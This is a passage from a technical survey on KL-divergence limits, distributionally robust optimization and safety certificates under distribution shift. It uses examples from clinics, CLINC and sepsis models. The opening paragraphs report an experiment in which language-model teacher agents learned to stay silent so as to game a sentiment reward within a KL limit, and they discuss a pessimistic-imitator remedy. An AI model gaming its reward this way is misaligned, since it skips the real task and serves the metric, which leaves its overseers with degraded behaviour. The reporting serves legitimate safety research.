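Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned agents based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding them for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The KL limit was 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the allowed divergence, and further silence added almost nothing to it. An automated judge preferred the original model to the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents in 89%.

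With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base policy does in only one of 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agents were probably more than 10 nats from real human behaviour. Silence was at least about as frequent in longer episodes with the same total budget. The budget should therefore apply to whole episodes. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, but that is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure to about 52%.

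The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agents exploited a simple behaviour that the predictive model had not ruled out, but that behaviour, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The theorem also concerns an uncomputable predictor.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people gives it. If three plausible models give an action 2%, 0.5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probability for any action is at most the true one, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. No practical version existed when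 the paper appeared, and the method may prevent an agent from doing much better than the people it imitates.

### Other limits on the new policy

Several papers replace KL with chi-square divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses it because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow on a new policy's responses. For best-of-16 sampling with no tied scores, the chi-square divergence is 7.26, so the reward model's mean absolute error on the selected responses is at most √8.26 ≈ 2.9 times its root-mean-square error under the trusted policy.

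*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared several penalties in five environments with flawed rewards. A chi-square penalty often did better than a KL penalty. Penalizing changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there consistently did better than penalizing changes in the choice of actions alone, since small changes in the actions can add up to a large change in the states visited. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the KL penalty. It trains the reward model to give low scores where it may be overestimating, and reports that a policy can then maximize the reward without exploiting the model's errors. But without a limit on the divergence, the trusted policy's failure rate no longer implies anything about the new policy's.

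*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the likelihood ratio directly and uses data from the trusted policy, π₀, to choose the limit. For a cap c, the constrained policy is proportional to the smaller of π, the unconstrained policy, and c × π₀. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1% under π₀, and 20%, 30% and 50% under π. With c = 4, the smaller values are 20%, 30% and 4%, which become 37%, 56% and 7% when divided by their sum. If only the third response breaks a rule, the cap reduces the failure rate from 50% to 7%. At c = 0.2, the cap applies to all three responses, so the constrained policy is the same as π₀.

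The method tries increasing values of c. For each, it reweights π₀'s recorded failures to estimate the constrained policy's failure rate, and it stops before the estimate exceeds the target. The estimate also counts one unseen case as a failure, with the largest weight any case could have. With 1,000 recorded cases and a target of 1%, this alone limits the largest weight to about 10 if the average weight is 1, even if π₀ never failed. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average failure rate exceeds the target by at most a small amount if replacing one recorded case barely changes the chosen c.

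In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of molecular design. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. With the cap, the developer could control this share, and when the target was above 60%, the search also found slightly better sequences because it wasted fewer tests. Failure rates this high are acceptable only where a failure does little harm, and the experiment does not show how the method performs for rare, serious failures. The calculation also uses approximate weights, whereas the theorem assumes exact ones.

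The guarantee holds on average over the recorded data and the contexts in which the policy acts. It assumes that the distribution of these contexts stays the same, so it covers the shift that the developer causes by changing the policy, but not a change in the users or their requests.

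## Where the size of the KL bound comes from

Every certificate and training method so far takes the radius ρ as given. In practice, ρ may have to allow for both sampling error, which is the gap between P and a finite sample from P, and deployment shift, which is the gap between P and Q. The allowance for sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. More training data cannot reduce the allowance for deployment shift, because scans from last year's machines do not show how next year's machines will differ.

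### Sampling error with finitely many outcomes

In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011) consider data with m possible outcomes. They centre the ball on P̂, the observed frequencies in N independent cases, and choose the radius ρ so that the ball contains P with a probability of about 95%.

1. When N is large, P̂ is close to P, and KL(P||P̂) is approximately half the sum of (P(i) − P̂(i))²/P̂(i) over all outcomes i.
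2. N times this sum is a version of Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic, which approximately follows the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.
3. The ball therefore contains P about 95% of the time if ρ is the 95% quantile of that distribution divided by 2N.

For the three clinics in the earlier example, the quantile is 5.99, so 1,000 cases give a radius of 0.003 nats. The change in the clinics' shares from 70/20/10 to 50/20/30 has a divergence of 0.16 nats, more than 50 times the radius. A million cases would cut the radius to 0.000003 nats, but the divergence would still be 0.16 nats.

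The radius grows with the number of outcomes, m. With 100 outcomes and 1,000 cases, it is 0.062 nats. If a statistical model with only d free parameters describes the probabilities, d replaces m − 1 and the radius is smaller at the same confidence level.

The 95% is only approximate, and it can be far too high when an outcome is rare. Suppose one of three outcomes has a true probability of 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 cases will not include that outcome 37% of the time, and KL(P||P̂) is then infinite. The ball therefore contains P at most 63% of the time, whatever its radius. Ben-Tal and colleagues mention corrections for small samples, but these only adjust the radius, so they do not solve this problem.

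Laplace smoothing does solve it, by adding one imaginary case of each outcome to the data. Yan, Zhou and Guo use it to bound the divergence for finite samples in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024). For three outcomes, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 1.06 nats, roughly 350 times the approximate radius. Large constants in the formula account for nearly all of this figure.

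### Sampling error with continuous data

For continuous data, as explained earlier, a KL ball around a sample never contains P. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) fixes this by combining KL with a distance between outcomes, such as the Wasserstein distance. The method lets the sample's probability move a short way before comparing the sample with another distribution. For example, each temperature reading can spread over a small interval. The spread-out sample can overlap with a continuous P, so the smoothed divergence can be finite.

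The worst-case risk over the smoothed ball is provably at least the true risk for all decisions at once, except with a probability that falls exponentially as N grows. With an ordinary KL ball, this guarantee can fail for continuous data even if the loss is continuous. With finitely many outcomes, the guarantee holds without smoothing, and no other method gives a tighter upper bound on the true risk at the same exponential rate.

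A Wasserstein ball alone can also contain a continuous P, but keeping its radius small takes much more data when each case has many measurements. With N cases and d > 2 measurements per case, the necessary radius shrinks only like N^(−1/d), so halving it when d is 10 takes about 1,000 times as many cases.

An analyst who only wants an upper limit on the average loss of one fixed model does not need a ball that contains P. Setting ρ = 1.35/N turns the small-radius approximation, mean + √(2ρ × variance), into the usual 95% upper confidence limit, the mean plus 1.645 standard errors. For N = 1,000 cases, the radius is 0.00135 nats, however many outcomes are possible. Liu and colleagues point out that an analyst who uses the same data to choose among many models must also limit the complexity of the model class.

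Shapiro and colleagues instead fit a family of continuous densities to the data and put the KL ball around the fitted density. They average the worst-case risk over the parameter values that remain plausible given the data. As N grows, the fit approaches the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, but that divergence can be above zero. For example, if the data follow a Laplace distribution and the analyst fits normal distributions, the divergence is 0.072 nats even with unlimited data, and the radius has to be large enough to cover it.

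### Why a sample cannot certify a finite KL

The developer needs deployment data to learn about deployment shift. But without further assumptions, even a large sample from Q cannot establish a finite upper limit on KL(Q||P) that is correct with probability at least 95% whatever Q is. This holds even if the developer knows P exactly.

1. Let R be a distribution over cases that are impossible under P, and let Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. The divergence is infinite for every positive ε, so any finite limit is wrong.
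2. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n cases comes from R. The cases are then indistinguishable from n draws from P.
3. Let a be the probability that the procedure returns a finite limit when Q equals P. Under the mixture, it returns a finite limit with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ × a.
4. This probability cannot exceed 5%. Since ε can be as small as we like, a is also at most 5%.

Such a procedure must therefore return "infinite" at least 95% of the time, even when nothing has shifted. If one deployment case in a million is of a kind that is impossible under P, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. The argument also works for a continuous P under which no case is impossible, because the adversary can choose a region so improbable under P that moving a share ε of the cases there makes the divergence arbitrarily large.

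*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that reliable learning from the training sample alone is generally impossible under arbitrary unknown shifts.

If there are finitely many outcomes and each has at least some minimum positive probability under P, the divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of one over that minimum. Data can reduce this limit. Suppose 1,000 deployment cases contain no example of a rare outcome. With 95% confidence, its probability under Q is at most 0.3%. If the minimum under P is one in a billion, this outcome contributes at most 0.045 nats. If the minimum is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it can contribute 0.67 nats. The developer also needs enough cases to estimate the probabilities of the other outcomes.

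One can also assume that no case is more than c times as likely in deployment as in training. The divergence is then at most ln c, which is 2.3 nats for c = 10. Very rare cases add little to it. With c = 10, an event with a probability of one in a million under P contributes at most 0.000023 nats.

Getting a bound well below ln c still requires a limited number of categories. Suppose P spreads its probability equally over a billion tiny cells, and Q doubles the probability of a randomly chosen half of them and removes the rest. No case becomes more than twice as likely, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With probability 99.9%, 1,000 deployment cases all fall into different cells, and the sample then looks just like one from P. Grouping the cells into a few categories makes a test practical, but the result applies only to the categories.

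A developer who has labelled deployment cases can more simply count the failures among them and compute a confidence limit on the failure rate directly. An estimate of the radius is mainly useful before deployment starts or for changes that have not happened yet, and it then depends on the assumption that future shifts will resemble observed ones.

### Past shifts and the CLINC data

A developer can measure the divergence between pairs of earlier datasets, such as those from successive years or different hospitals. If the next shift is exchangeable with 19 past ones, its divergence exceeds the largest of theirs with probability at most 5%, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Cauchois and colleagues apply a similar idea to parts of a single dataset.

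Grouping cases into categories can hide part of the shift and make the measured divergence too small. Random variation can make it too large, giving a positive value even when there is no shift. For example, with 100 categories of known probability and 1,000 new cases, the measured divergence averages about 0.05 nats without any shift.

In CLINC, the dataset of virtual-assistant requests mentioned earlier, the rise in out-of-scope requests from 6.25% to 18.18% implies a KL divergence of at least 0.083 nats. Changes in the wording of requests, or in the mix of tasks within the assistant's scope, could add to it.

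*Available Guardrails* used CLINC to test a certificate under larger shifts. The assistant answers only when it is confident enough, and the certificate requires at least 90% of its answers to be correct. When 30% of requests were out of scope, 75.3% of the answers were correct under the old confidence thresholds. A rise in that share from 6.25% to 30% is a divergence of 0.27 nats, so a bound of ρ = 0.083, set from the observed change, would not have covered it.

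Reweighting the calibration data by the true shares raised the proportion of correct answers to 93.5%, but the assistant answered only 45.5% of requests. When the developer had to estimate the new shares from the data, the assistant answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of its answers were correct, which was below the target.

The other tests used conditional shifts, which turned some confident correct answers into errors that reweighting the requests cannot correct. At 5% severity, recalibration on new labels brought the share of correct answers to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system could not certify any threshold and answered nothing.

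*Available Guardrails* also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of requests. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A developer who plans to start with a small radius and recalibrate after an alarm may therefore serve many users before the alarm.

### Expert limits on group shares

Experts may be able to bound how much the mix of groups will change. Suppose three clinics have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and experts say that no share will change by more than 10 percentage points. Because KL is convex, its largest value over the permitted mixes occurs at a corner of the set. Here that corner is 70%, 30% and 0%, where the divergence is 0.122 nats.

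A KL ball of that radius contains every permitted mix, but also many others. For example, clinic C's share could rise to 27.5%, above the experts' limit of 20%. The adversary can also change the patients within each clinic.

The difference is large for failure rates. Suppose the model fails on 5% of cases from clinic C and 1% of all others, so its overall failure rate is 1.4%. That rate can rise to 1.8% under the experts' limits, but to about 10% over the KL ball. A developer who trusts the experts and trusts that nothing will change within the clinics should use the limits on the shares directly.

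### Alternatives that past data cannot rule out

Economists have used statistical detection to decide how much model error a decision maker should guard against. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) consider a decision maker who has a model of the economy and a limited record of past data, and who prepares for alternatives that would be hard to distinguish from the model with that much data.

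The detection-error probability measures this difficulty. Suppose a record comes from the model or from one alternative, with equal probability, and a tester chooses whichever makes the record more likely. The detection-error probability is the probability that the tester chooses wrongly. It is 50% if the model and the alternative are identical. Otherwise, it falls as the record gets longer.

For a normal measurement whose mean differs between the two models, an error probability of 10% corresponds to a total divergence of 3.3 nats over the record, or 0.033 nats per case for 100 independent cases and 0.0033 for 1,000. Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error probability for a wide class of continuous-time processes. If the alternative adds a constant drift, the bound is ½ exp(−K/4), where K is the total divergence. At 3.3 nats the bound is 22%, compared with the actual 10%,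 so it is fairly loose in this example.

A radius based on detection from past records shrinks as the records grow, just like a radius for sampling error. It suits a decision maker whose model may be wrong about a process that stays the same, but not a hospital about to buy new scanners, because past records could not have revealed that change.

A developer who plans to label 1,000 deployment cases could also use 0.0033 nats as the size of a shift that monitoring may well miss. However, the calculation assumes that the tester knows the exact alternative. By Pinsker's inequality, a small total KL divergence makes two models hard to tell apart, but a large one does not always make them easy to tell apart. For example, the mixture with one impossible case in a million has infinite KL divergence but is almost undetectable in 10,000 cases.

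### The smallest shift that causes an intolerable loss

An analyst can also start from a tolerable loss and work back to the size of the shift. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) define the stability of a system at a threshold y as the smallest KL(Q||P) for which the average loss under Q is at least y. They argue that people find it easier to choose a tolerable loss than a number of nats.

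Stability is the inverse of the worst-case risk. If the worst-case risk at radius ρ is y, the stability at threshold y is ρ. It has the formula

stability = maximum over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − ln E_P[exp(λ × loss)] },

and the smallest harmful shift is again an exponential tilt, with λ in the place of 1/α. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 1 and 10, the average loss is 0.19. A shift of 0.0118 nats is enough to double it.

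If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, stability is the KL divergence of the intolerable failure rate from the present one. With an intolerable rate of 1%, stability is 0.014 nats for a model that now fails on 0.1% of cases and 0.082 nats for one that fails on one in a million. The change in out-of-scope requests in CLINC was 0.083 nats, which is nearly six times the first value and slightly larger than the second.

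Namkoong and colleagues estimate stability from n losses by replacing the average under P with the sample average and searching for the best λ. The estimate is infinite whenever y exceeds the largest loss in the sample, so a test without failures appears to show unlimited stability. A confidence limit on the failure rate avoids this error. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, so the stability at a threshold of 1% is at least 0.025 nats.

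For losses whose tail falls roughly like exp(−σt), the error of the estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2) or n^(−a/(σy)), whichever is slower. Here y is the threshold, and a, which lies between 1/2 and 1, describes the shape of the tail. With σ = 1 and a = 0.9, halving the error takes four times as much data at a threshold of 1.5, but 32 times as much at 4.5. A higher threshold requires a stronger tilt, so a few very large losses dominate the average of exp(λ × loss).

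Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the analyst doesn't know σ, the error may shrink only like 1/ln n, so halving it would require squaring the number of cases.

They compared three ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue, using 100,000 runs of each. One was a simple rule that sets priority by the current cost of waiting and the speed of service, and another was a neural network trained on the simulator. The threshold was about twice the network's average cost.

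| Policy | Average cost | Stability in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The network had the lowest average cost, but the simple rule had slightly higher stability. The simple rule was also more robust in tests with five particular shifts, including a sudden increase in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service. These tests are limited evidence that a ranking by KL stability predicts performance under other shifts.

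In another experiment, two models predicted whether people with low incomes had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. Both were trained on data from 2015 and were almost equally accurate on new data from that year, but their accuracy diverged in later years. Namkoong and colleagues limited the shift to ten variables, including employment, education and health status, and assumed that the distribution of everything else given those variables stayed the same. The adversary could then make certain groups more common but could not pick out individual errors. In both experiments, the systems with the highest stability still performed well after the shifts.

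The method resembles an argument about smoking and lung cancer. Researchers calculated how strong an unobserved cause, such as a hormone, would have to be to explain away the association. The required strength was unrealistic, which made the finding more credible. Similarly, a stability of 0.0118 nats has practical meaning only if the analyst can judge whether a shift of that size is realistic.

### Robust satisficing

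Robust satisficing limits how quickly the loss grows as the shift gets larger. The developer chooses an acceptable average loss τ, somewhat above the lowest that training can achieve. In the KL version, training then finds the model with the smallest number λ for which

average loss under Q ≤ τ + λ KL(Q||P̂)

holds for every Q with a finite divergence from the training sample. Yan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to finding the smallest λ at which the tilted loss, λ ln E_P̂[exp(loss/λ)], is at most τ.

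For a given model, the limit is a straight line that touches the curve of worst-case risk at one radius. The table uses the example with losses of 0, 1 and 10 as the training sample. With τ = 0.36, the smallest λ is about 5.69.

| KL from the sample | Exact worst-case average loss | Limit from robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 3.21 |

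Yan and colleagues present a guarantee that extends beyond a fixed ball as an advantage over DRO. But the dual formula for DRO gives the same straight line if the analyst holds α at 5.69 and varies ρ. Choosing τ = 0.36 therefore has the same effect here as choosing a radius of 0.05, although a developer may find a loss easier to discuss than a radius. The line gives no finite bound for a shift with infinite KL divergence.

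Their extension for grouped data uses the chain rule to assign separate growth rates to changes in the group shares and changes within groups. A developer who expects mainly the shares to change can put more weight on reducing the rate for shares. The KL methods did better than existing ones in experiments on changes in class frequencies, rare classes and fairness between groups.

Li and colleagues compare robust satisficing with DRO in theory, using the Wasserstein distance W between training and deployment data instead of KL. They measure the excess loss of a trained model over the best possible model in deployment. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between inputs. Leaving out sampling error and a term that all three methods share, their upper bounds are:

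- for ERM, L × W,
- for DRO, L × the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball, plus a penalty that grows with the radius,
- for robust satisficing, k × W, plus the extra training loss that the developer accepts, where k is at most L.

DRO thus reduces the distance that counts, while robust satisficing reduces the loss per unit of distance. In this theory, DRO does better when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

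In simulations of stock planning with rising demand, robust satisficing had lower costs when early orders were cheap and planners had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and reversed when planners had overestimated the rise. The bounds do not apply directly to KL, which has no counterpart to L. Upper bounds alone also do not prove that one method always does better.

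### The judgment that remains

Developers still have to judge which shifts are plausible when they use stability or robust satisficing. With stability, they make that judgment after the calculation, by asking whether a shift of the computed size could happen. With robust satisficing, they choose τ, but they need a value for the divergence to calculate the limit on the loss. Li and colleagues also use partial information about the shift to choose τ.

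These methods can still make the judgment easier when the developer only has to choose between two models. If one model has the lower worst-case risk at every radius, the developer can choose it without deciding on a radius. Otherwise, it may be enough to know whether the shift is above or below a single value. Suppose one model has the losses of 0, 1 and 10 from the example, with an average of 0.19, and another always has a loss of 0.4. The worst-case risk of the first reaches 0.4 at 0.014 nats, so the developer only needs to judge whether the shift could exceed that value, which is about a sixth of the smallest divergence consistent with the change in CLINC.

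## How conservative the bounds are on real shifts

A guarantee can hold and still be far above the failure rate in deployment, for three possible reasons. The radius may be larger than the actual shift. The uncertainty set may contain distributions that could never arise. And the worst-case distribution puts more weight on the examples the model gets wrong, while many real shifts are unrelated to the model's errors.

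### The three causes in one example

The three clinics again have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model fails on 5% of cases from clinic C and 1% of all others, for an overall failure rate of 1.4%. The developer assumes a radius of 0.1 nats. In deployment, clinic B grows from 20% to 32.7% of cases, the other two shrink in proportion, and nothing changes within the clinics. The divergence is 0.044 nats.

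| Deployment distributions considered | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|
| All within 0.1 nats | 9.3% |
| All within 0.044 nats | 6.1% |
| Only changes in the clinics' shares, within 0.044 nats | 1.8% |
| The actual shift | 1.3% |

Correcting the radius lowers the bound by 3.2 percentage points, and ruling out changes within clinics lowers it by another 4.3. The last half point arises because the growth happened at clinic B instead of clinic C. The sizes of the first two reductions depend on their order. If the developer ruled out changes within clinics first, the bound would fall to 2.0%, and correcting the radius would then lower it by only 0.2 points. Here, knowing what kind of shift to expect lowers the bound much more than knowing its size.

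Whether a shift is concentrated on the model's errors matters more when the shift consists of many small, unrelated changes. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of case, and the model fails on 100 of them. In deployment, a random half of the kinds disappear and the rest become twice as common, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The failure rate stays close to 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, because about half of the failing kinds disappear too. An adversarial shift with the same divergence could raise the failure rate to 28%, because KL measures how much the probabilities change but not whether the changes make failures more common.

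Li and colleagues observe that real shifts often do not follow the worst-case direction. In their simulations, a shop orders two products, and DRO leads it to order more of product 2 because running out of that product is more expensive. The extra stock could reduce costs when demand rose mainly for product 2. But when demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO did increasingly worse than ERM as the assumed shift grew well beyond the true one. These simulations limit the change in average demand instead of the KL divergence, but the worst-case shift under a KL bound can also raise demand for the wrong product.

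### The replication study

Jin and colleagues also used their 680 replication studies to compare KL bounds with real shifts. The studies come from the Pipeline project, in which laboratories tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgment, and Many Labs 1, in which 36 sites repeated well-known psychology experiments. For each hypothesis and pair of sites, they treated the results at one site as known and predicted the estimated effect at the other with a 95% interval, using only the participants' characteristics, such as age and gender, from the second site.

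The KL intervals allow for a conditional shift, which remains after reweighting the participants.

1. Reweight the participants at the first site to match the characteristics of those at the second.
2. Estimate the remaining divergence. A classifier estimates the likelihood ratio for characteristics and outcomes together, another estimates it for characteristics alone, and dividing the two gives the ratio for outcomes given characteristics.
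3. Repeat this for every pair of sites, and use the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences as the radius.
4. Find the smallest and largest effects in a KL ball of this radius around the reweighted data. They are the ends of the interval.

In the main test, the second step uses outcomes from the target sites, which a researcher would not have when making the prediction. Jin and colleagues therefore treat these intervals as a reference rather than a usable method. They add that rigorous intervals would be even wider, because theirs ignore uncertainty in the estimated radius and do not fully account for sampling error in the target result.

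Their own method assumes that the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift when both are on a standardized scale. For each characteristic, it computes the difference between the two sites' averages in standard deviations, then takes the root mean square of these differences. If the result is 0.1, the interval extends 0.1 standard deviations on either side of the reweighted estimate, where the standard deviation is that of the variation the characteristics do not explain. The method needs no outcomes from the target site.

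The KL intervals reached 95% coverage but were much wider than those of the new method, which reached 95% for most hypotheses. Reweighting alone sometimes had lower coverage than assuming no shift, because it underestimated the remaining uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues also ran tests in which the radius came from other hypotheses, other sites or both, so a researcher could have computed it in advance. The KL intervals were again much wider than those of the new method, which used the same earlier data for calibration. The new intervals had close to 95% coverage and were nearly as short as intervals based on full knowledge of how the sites differed.

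The study does not separate the causes of the excess width. A 99th-percentile radius is larger than the estimated shift for almost every pair of sites, and noise in the estimates may raise the radius further. The ratios of conditional to covariate shift were also roughly normally distributed, as they would be if many small, independent changes had reweighted the population, which suggests that the shifts did not target the effects under study.

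Such random changes would also explain why the conditional shift was usually the smaller of the two. Experimenters assign treatments with fixed probabilities, and the randomness of this assignment adds to the standard deviation that scales the conditional shift, but not to the shift itself. Without this scaling, the conditional shift usually contributed more to the differences between sites, because the participants' characteristics explained little of the outcome.

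The conclusions apply only to careful replications. As a counterexample, Jin and colleagues describe a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. A hospital that changes its scanner supplier is closer to this counterexample. The Pipeline project also invited laboratories whose participants seemed likely to reproduce the original findings, which favours methods that assume mild shifts. The study also concerns average effects. KL bounds inflate the probability of a rare failure far more than they inflate an average effect, so they could be even looser for rare failures if the shift is equally random.

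### Robust training on natural shifts

If real shifts targeted a model's errors, training against the worst case should help in deployment. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, 2026) tested DRO on natural shifts in five tabular datasets, including census data from different US states. Most often, the shift was in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. DRO did no better overall than ordinary training, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of uncertainty set or radius.

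*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the type of model can affect scores even without robust training. Across five datasets, a neural network trained by ERM had a mean score of 72.1 and a worst score of 44.7. TabICL, a foundation model for tabular data, scored 73.6 and 47.5. Differences on single datasets were larger. XGBoost, a tree-based method, had a worst score 7 points above the network's on Adult and 8 points below it on Bank.

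Older benchmarks gave similar results. WhyShift, a 2023 predecessor of the tabular benchmark, found that changes in the outcome given the inputs were the most common type of shift. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz reported in 2021 that none of the methods in their image benchmark, including group DRO, beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one point.

These comparisons are limited evidence about the direction of real shifts, because for classifiers, DRO over individual cases ranks models in the same order as ERM, so the two could tie even if an adversary had chosen the shift. The benchmarks do show that, without evidence about the particular shift, a developer should not expect robust training to help.

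### Sets that limit the shift to inputs or labels

A developer who knows which part of the distribution will change can use a narrower set of distributions. The simplest such set lets only the input distribution change. Suppose a model fails with probability 10% on every input because the outcomes are noisy. Changing the input distribution cannot alter the failure rate, whereas a joint KL ball of 0.1 nats allows it to rise to 25.7%. But if the input determines the outcome, as it nearly does in many image tasks, the restriction does not tighten the bound, because the adversary can shift weight to exactly those inputs on which the model fails.

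With unlabelled inputs from deployment, the developer can improve the bound further by estimating the change in the inputs, reweighting the test data to match and putting a KL ball around the result, as Jin and colleagues did. Suppose the clinics' shares move from 70/20/10 to 50/20/30, a known shift of 0.16 nats, and the developer allows another 0.02 nats for everything else. A single ball around the old distribution needs a radius of 0.18 nats and gives a worst-case failure rate of 13%. Reweighting first raises the estimated failure rate from 1.4% to 2.2%, but the smaller ball around the reweighted data gives a worst case of only 5.7%. The improvement depends on accurate weights, which are hard to estimate when the inputs are complex, and the 0.02 nats is still an assumption.

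In a label shift, the shares of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) puts the KL ball around the class shares alone. The paper tests this approach with the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The classifier's overall error rate was about 24%, but some classes had error rates near 80%.

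A joint KL ball of 0.1 nats would allow the overall error rate to rise from 24% to 44%. If only the class shares can change, and the classes' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the small-radius approximation gives a worst case of only about 31%, because the adversary can put more weight on difficult classes but not on the misclassified photographs within them.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks against the worst-case class shares. Compared with ERM, this reduced error under adversarial class shares by about 2.5 points on held-out images and about 8 points on the training images. A training radius of 0.1 nats worked best. Smaller radii helped less, and larger ones made training unstable. The method also beat both weighting all classes equally and training only for the worst class. Because the test shifts were adversarial, these results do not show how much the method helps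 when class shares change naturally. At 1 nat, the adversary was already concentrating on a few hard classes, which would rarely happen in deployment.

A label-shift set assumes that the inputs within each class stay the same, which may not be true. If a new strain of a disease produces different symptoms, the guarantee would be invalid even if the number of patients had been forecast perfectly.

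### Sets that limit the shift to one process

Some shifts change one step in how the data arise, rather than the inputs as a whole or the labels. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They let the way doctors order laboratory tests vary while keeping the patients' demographics and disease status fixed. Their method finds the group with the highest expected loss among those that contain a fraction f of patients and have the same mix of demographics and disease status as all patients. No case can then become more than 1/f times as likely, so the KL divergence is at most ln(1/f).

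Allowing only test ordering to change made the worst case more realistic, because the age distribution stayed the same. When all the inputs could change, the worst 60% of cases had a very different age distribution from the hospital's patients.

Subbaswamy and colleagues then compared the estimates with a real shift. A second hospital had similar patients but a test-ordering rate of 23%, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of cases also had a rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly matched its estimated accuracy on those cases. The real shift was therefore nearly as harmful as the worst one in the narrow set, and the bound was hardly conservative.

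This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals, and the choice of 39% relied on the second hospital's ordering rate. Doubling the rate also reduced accuracy only slightly, so there was little room for a large gap between actual and worst-case performance.

Even when the shift is limited to test ordering, the worst case can still be implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates a hospital where doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If f is below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A KL limit on test ordering has the same problem, since this hospital is only 1.31 nats from the original.

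Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift by a few numbers and limit their size. For example, one number could be the amount added to every patient's log-odds of being tested. Adding 1 increases the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones, which is a divergence of 0.09 nats. With the same divergence, an adversary who can change the two rates separately could raise the healthy patients' rate to 47% and lower the sick patients' rate to 53%, so that a test order would provide almost no information about the disease.

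They also tested a classifier of synthetic face images on shifts defined by 31 numbers, which control changes in attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst small shift reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. All 400 random shifts of the same size did less harm, so targeting the model's errors still makes a shift more harmful, even within this narrow set of shifts. When the limit on shift size was four times as large, the worst shifts lowered accuracy by 23% on average.

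Thams and colleagues warn of false confidence. If the chosen numbers do not describe an important real change, the calculated worst-case loss will be too low. The wide KL ball may cover that change, which is the main reason to prefer it when the developer does not know what will shift.

### Shifts that harm decisions

Even a precise bound on prediction error can fail to capture the harm from decisions based on those predictions. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency department with a scarce treatment. Some patients have unpredictable outcomes but almost never need the treatment, while others are easier to predict but vary widely in their needs. The shift that maximizes prediction error brings in more of the unpredictable patients, which leaves enough treatment for almost everyone who needs it. A shift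 toward patients with varied needs could lead to worse allocations, even though the predictions would be better. In tests on real data, the worst shift by one measure often differed greatly from the worst by another.

Ren and colleagues also allow for patients who arrive together. Suppose a hospital with 20 beds sees 100 patients a day, and each has an independent 10% chance of needing a bed. Demand exceeds 20 beds on about one day in 1,200. Now suppose the chance is 55% on one day in ten, during outbreaks, and 5% on all other days. The average is still 10%, so the divergence for a single patient is zero, but demand exceeds 20 beds on about one day in ten. A KL bound for single patients would not account for this shift, so the bound has to apply to whole days.

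### When a conservative bound is justified

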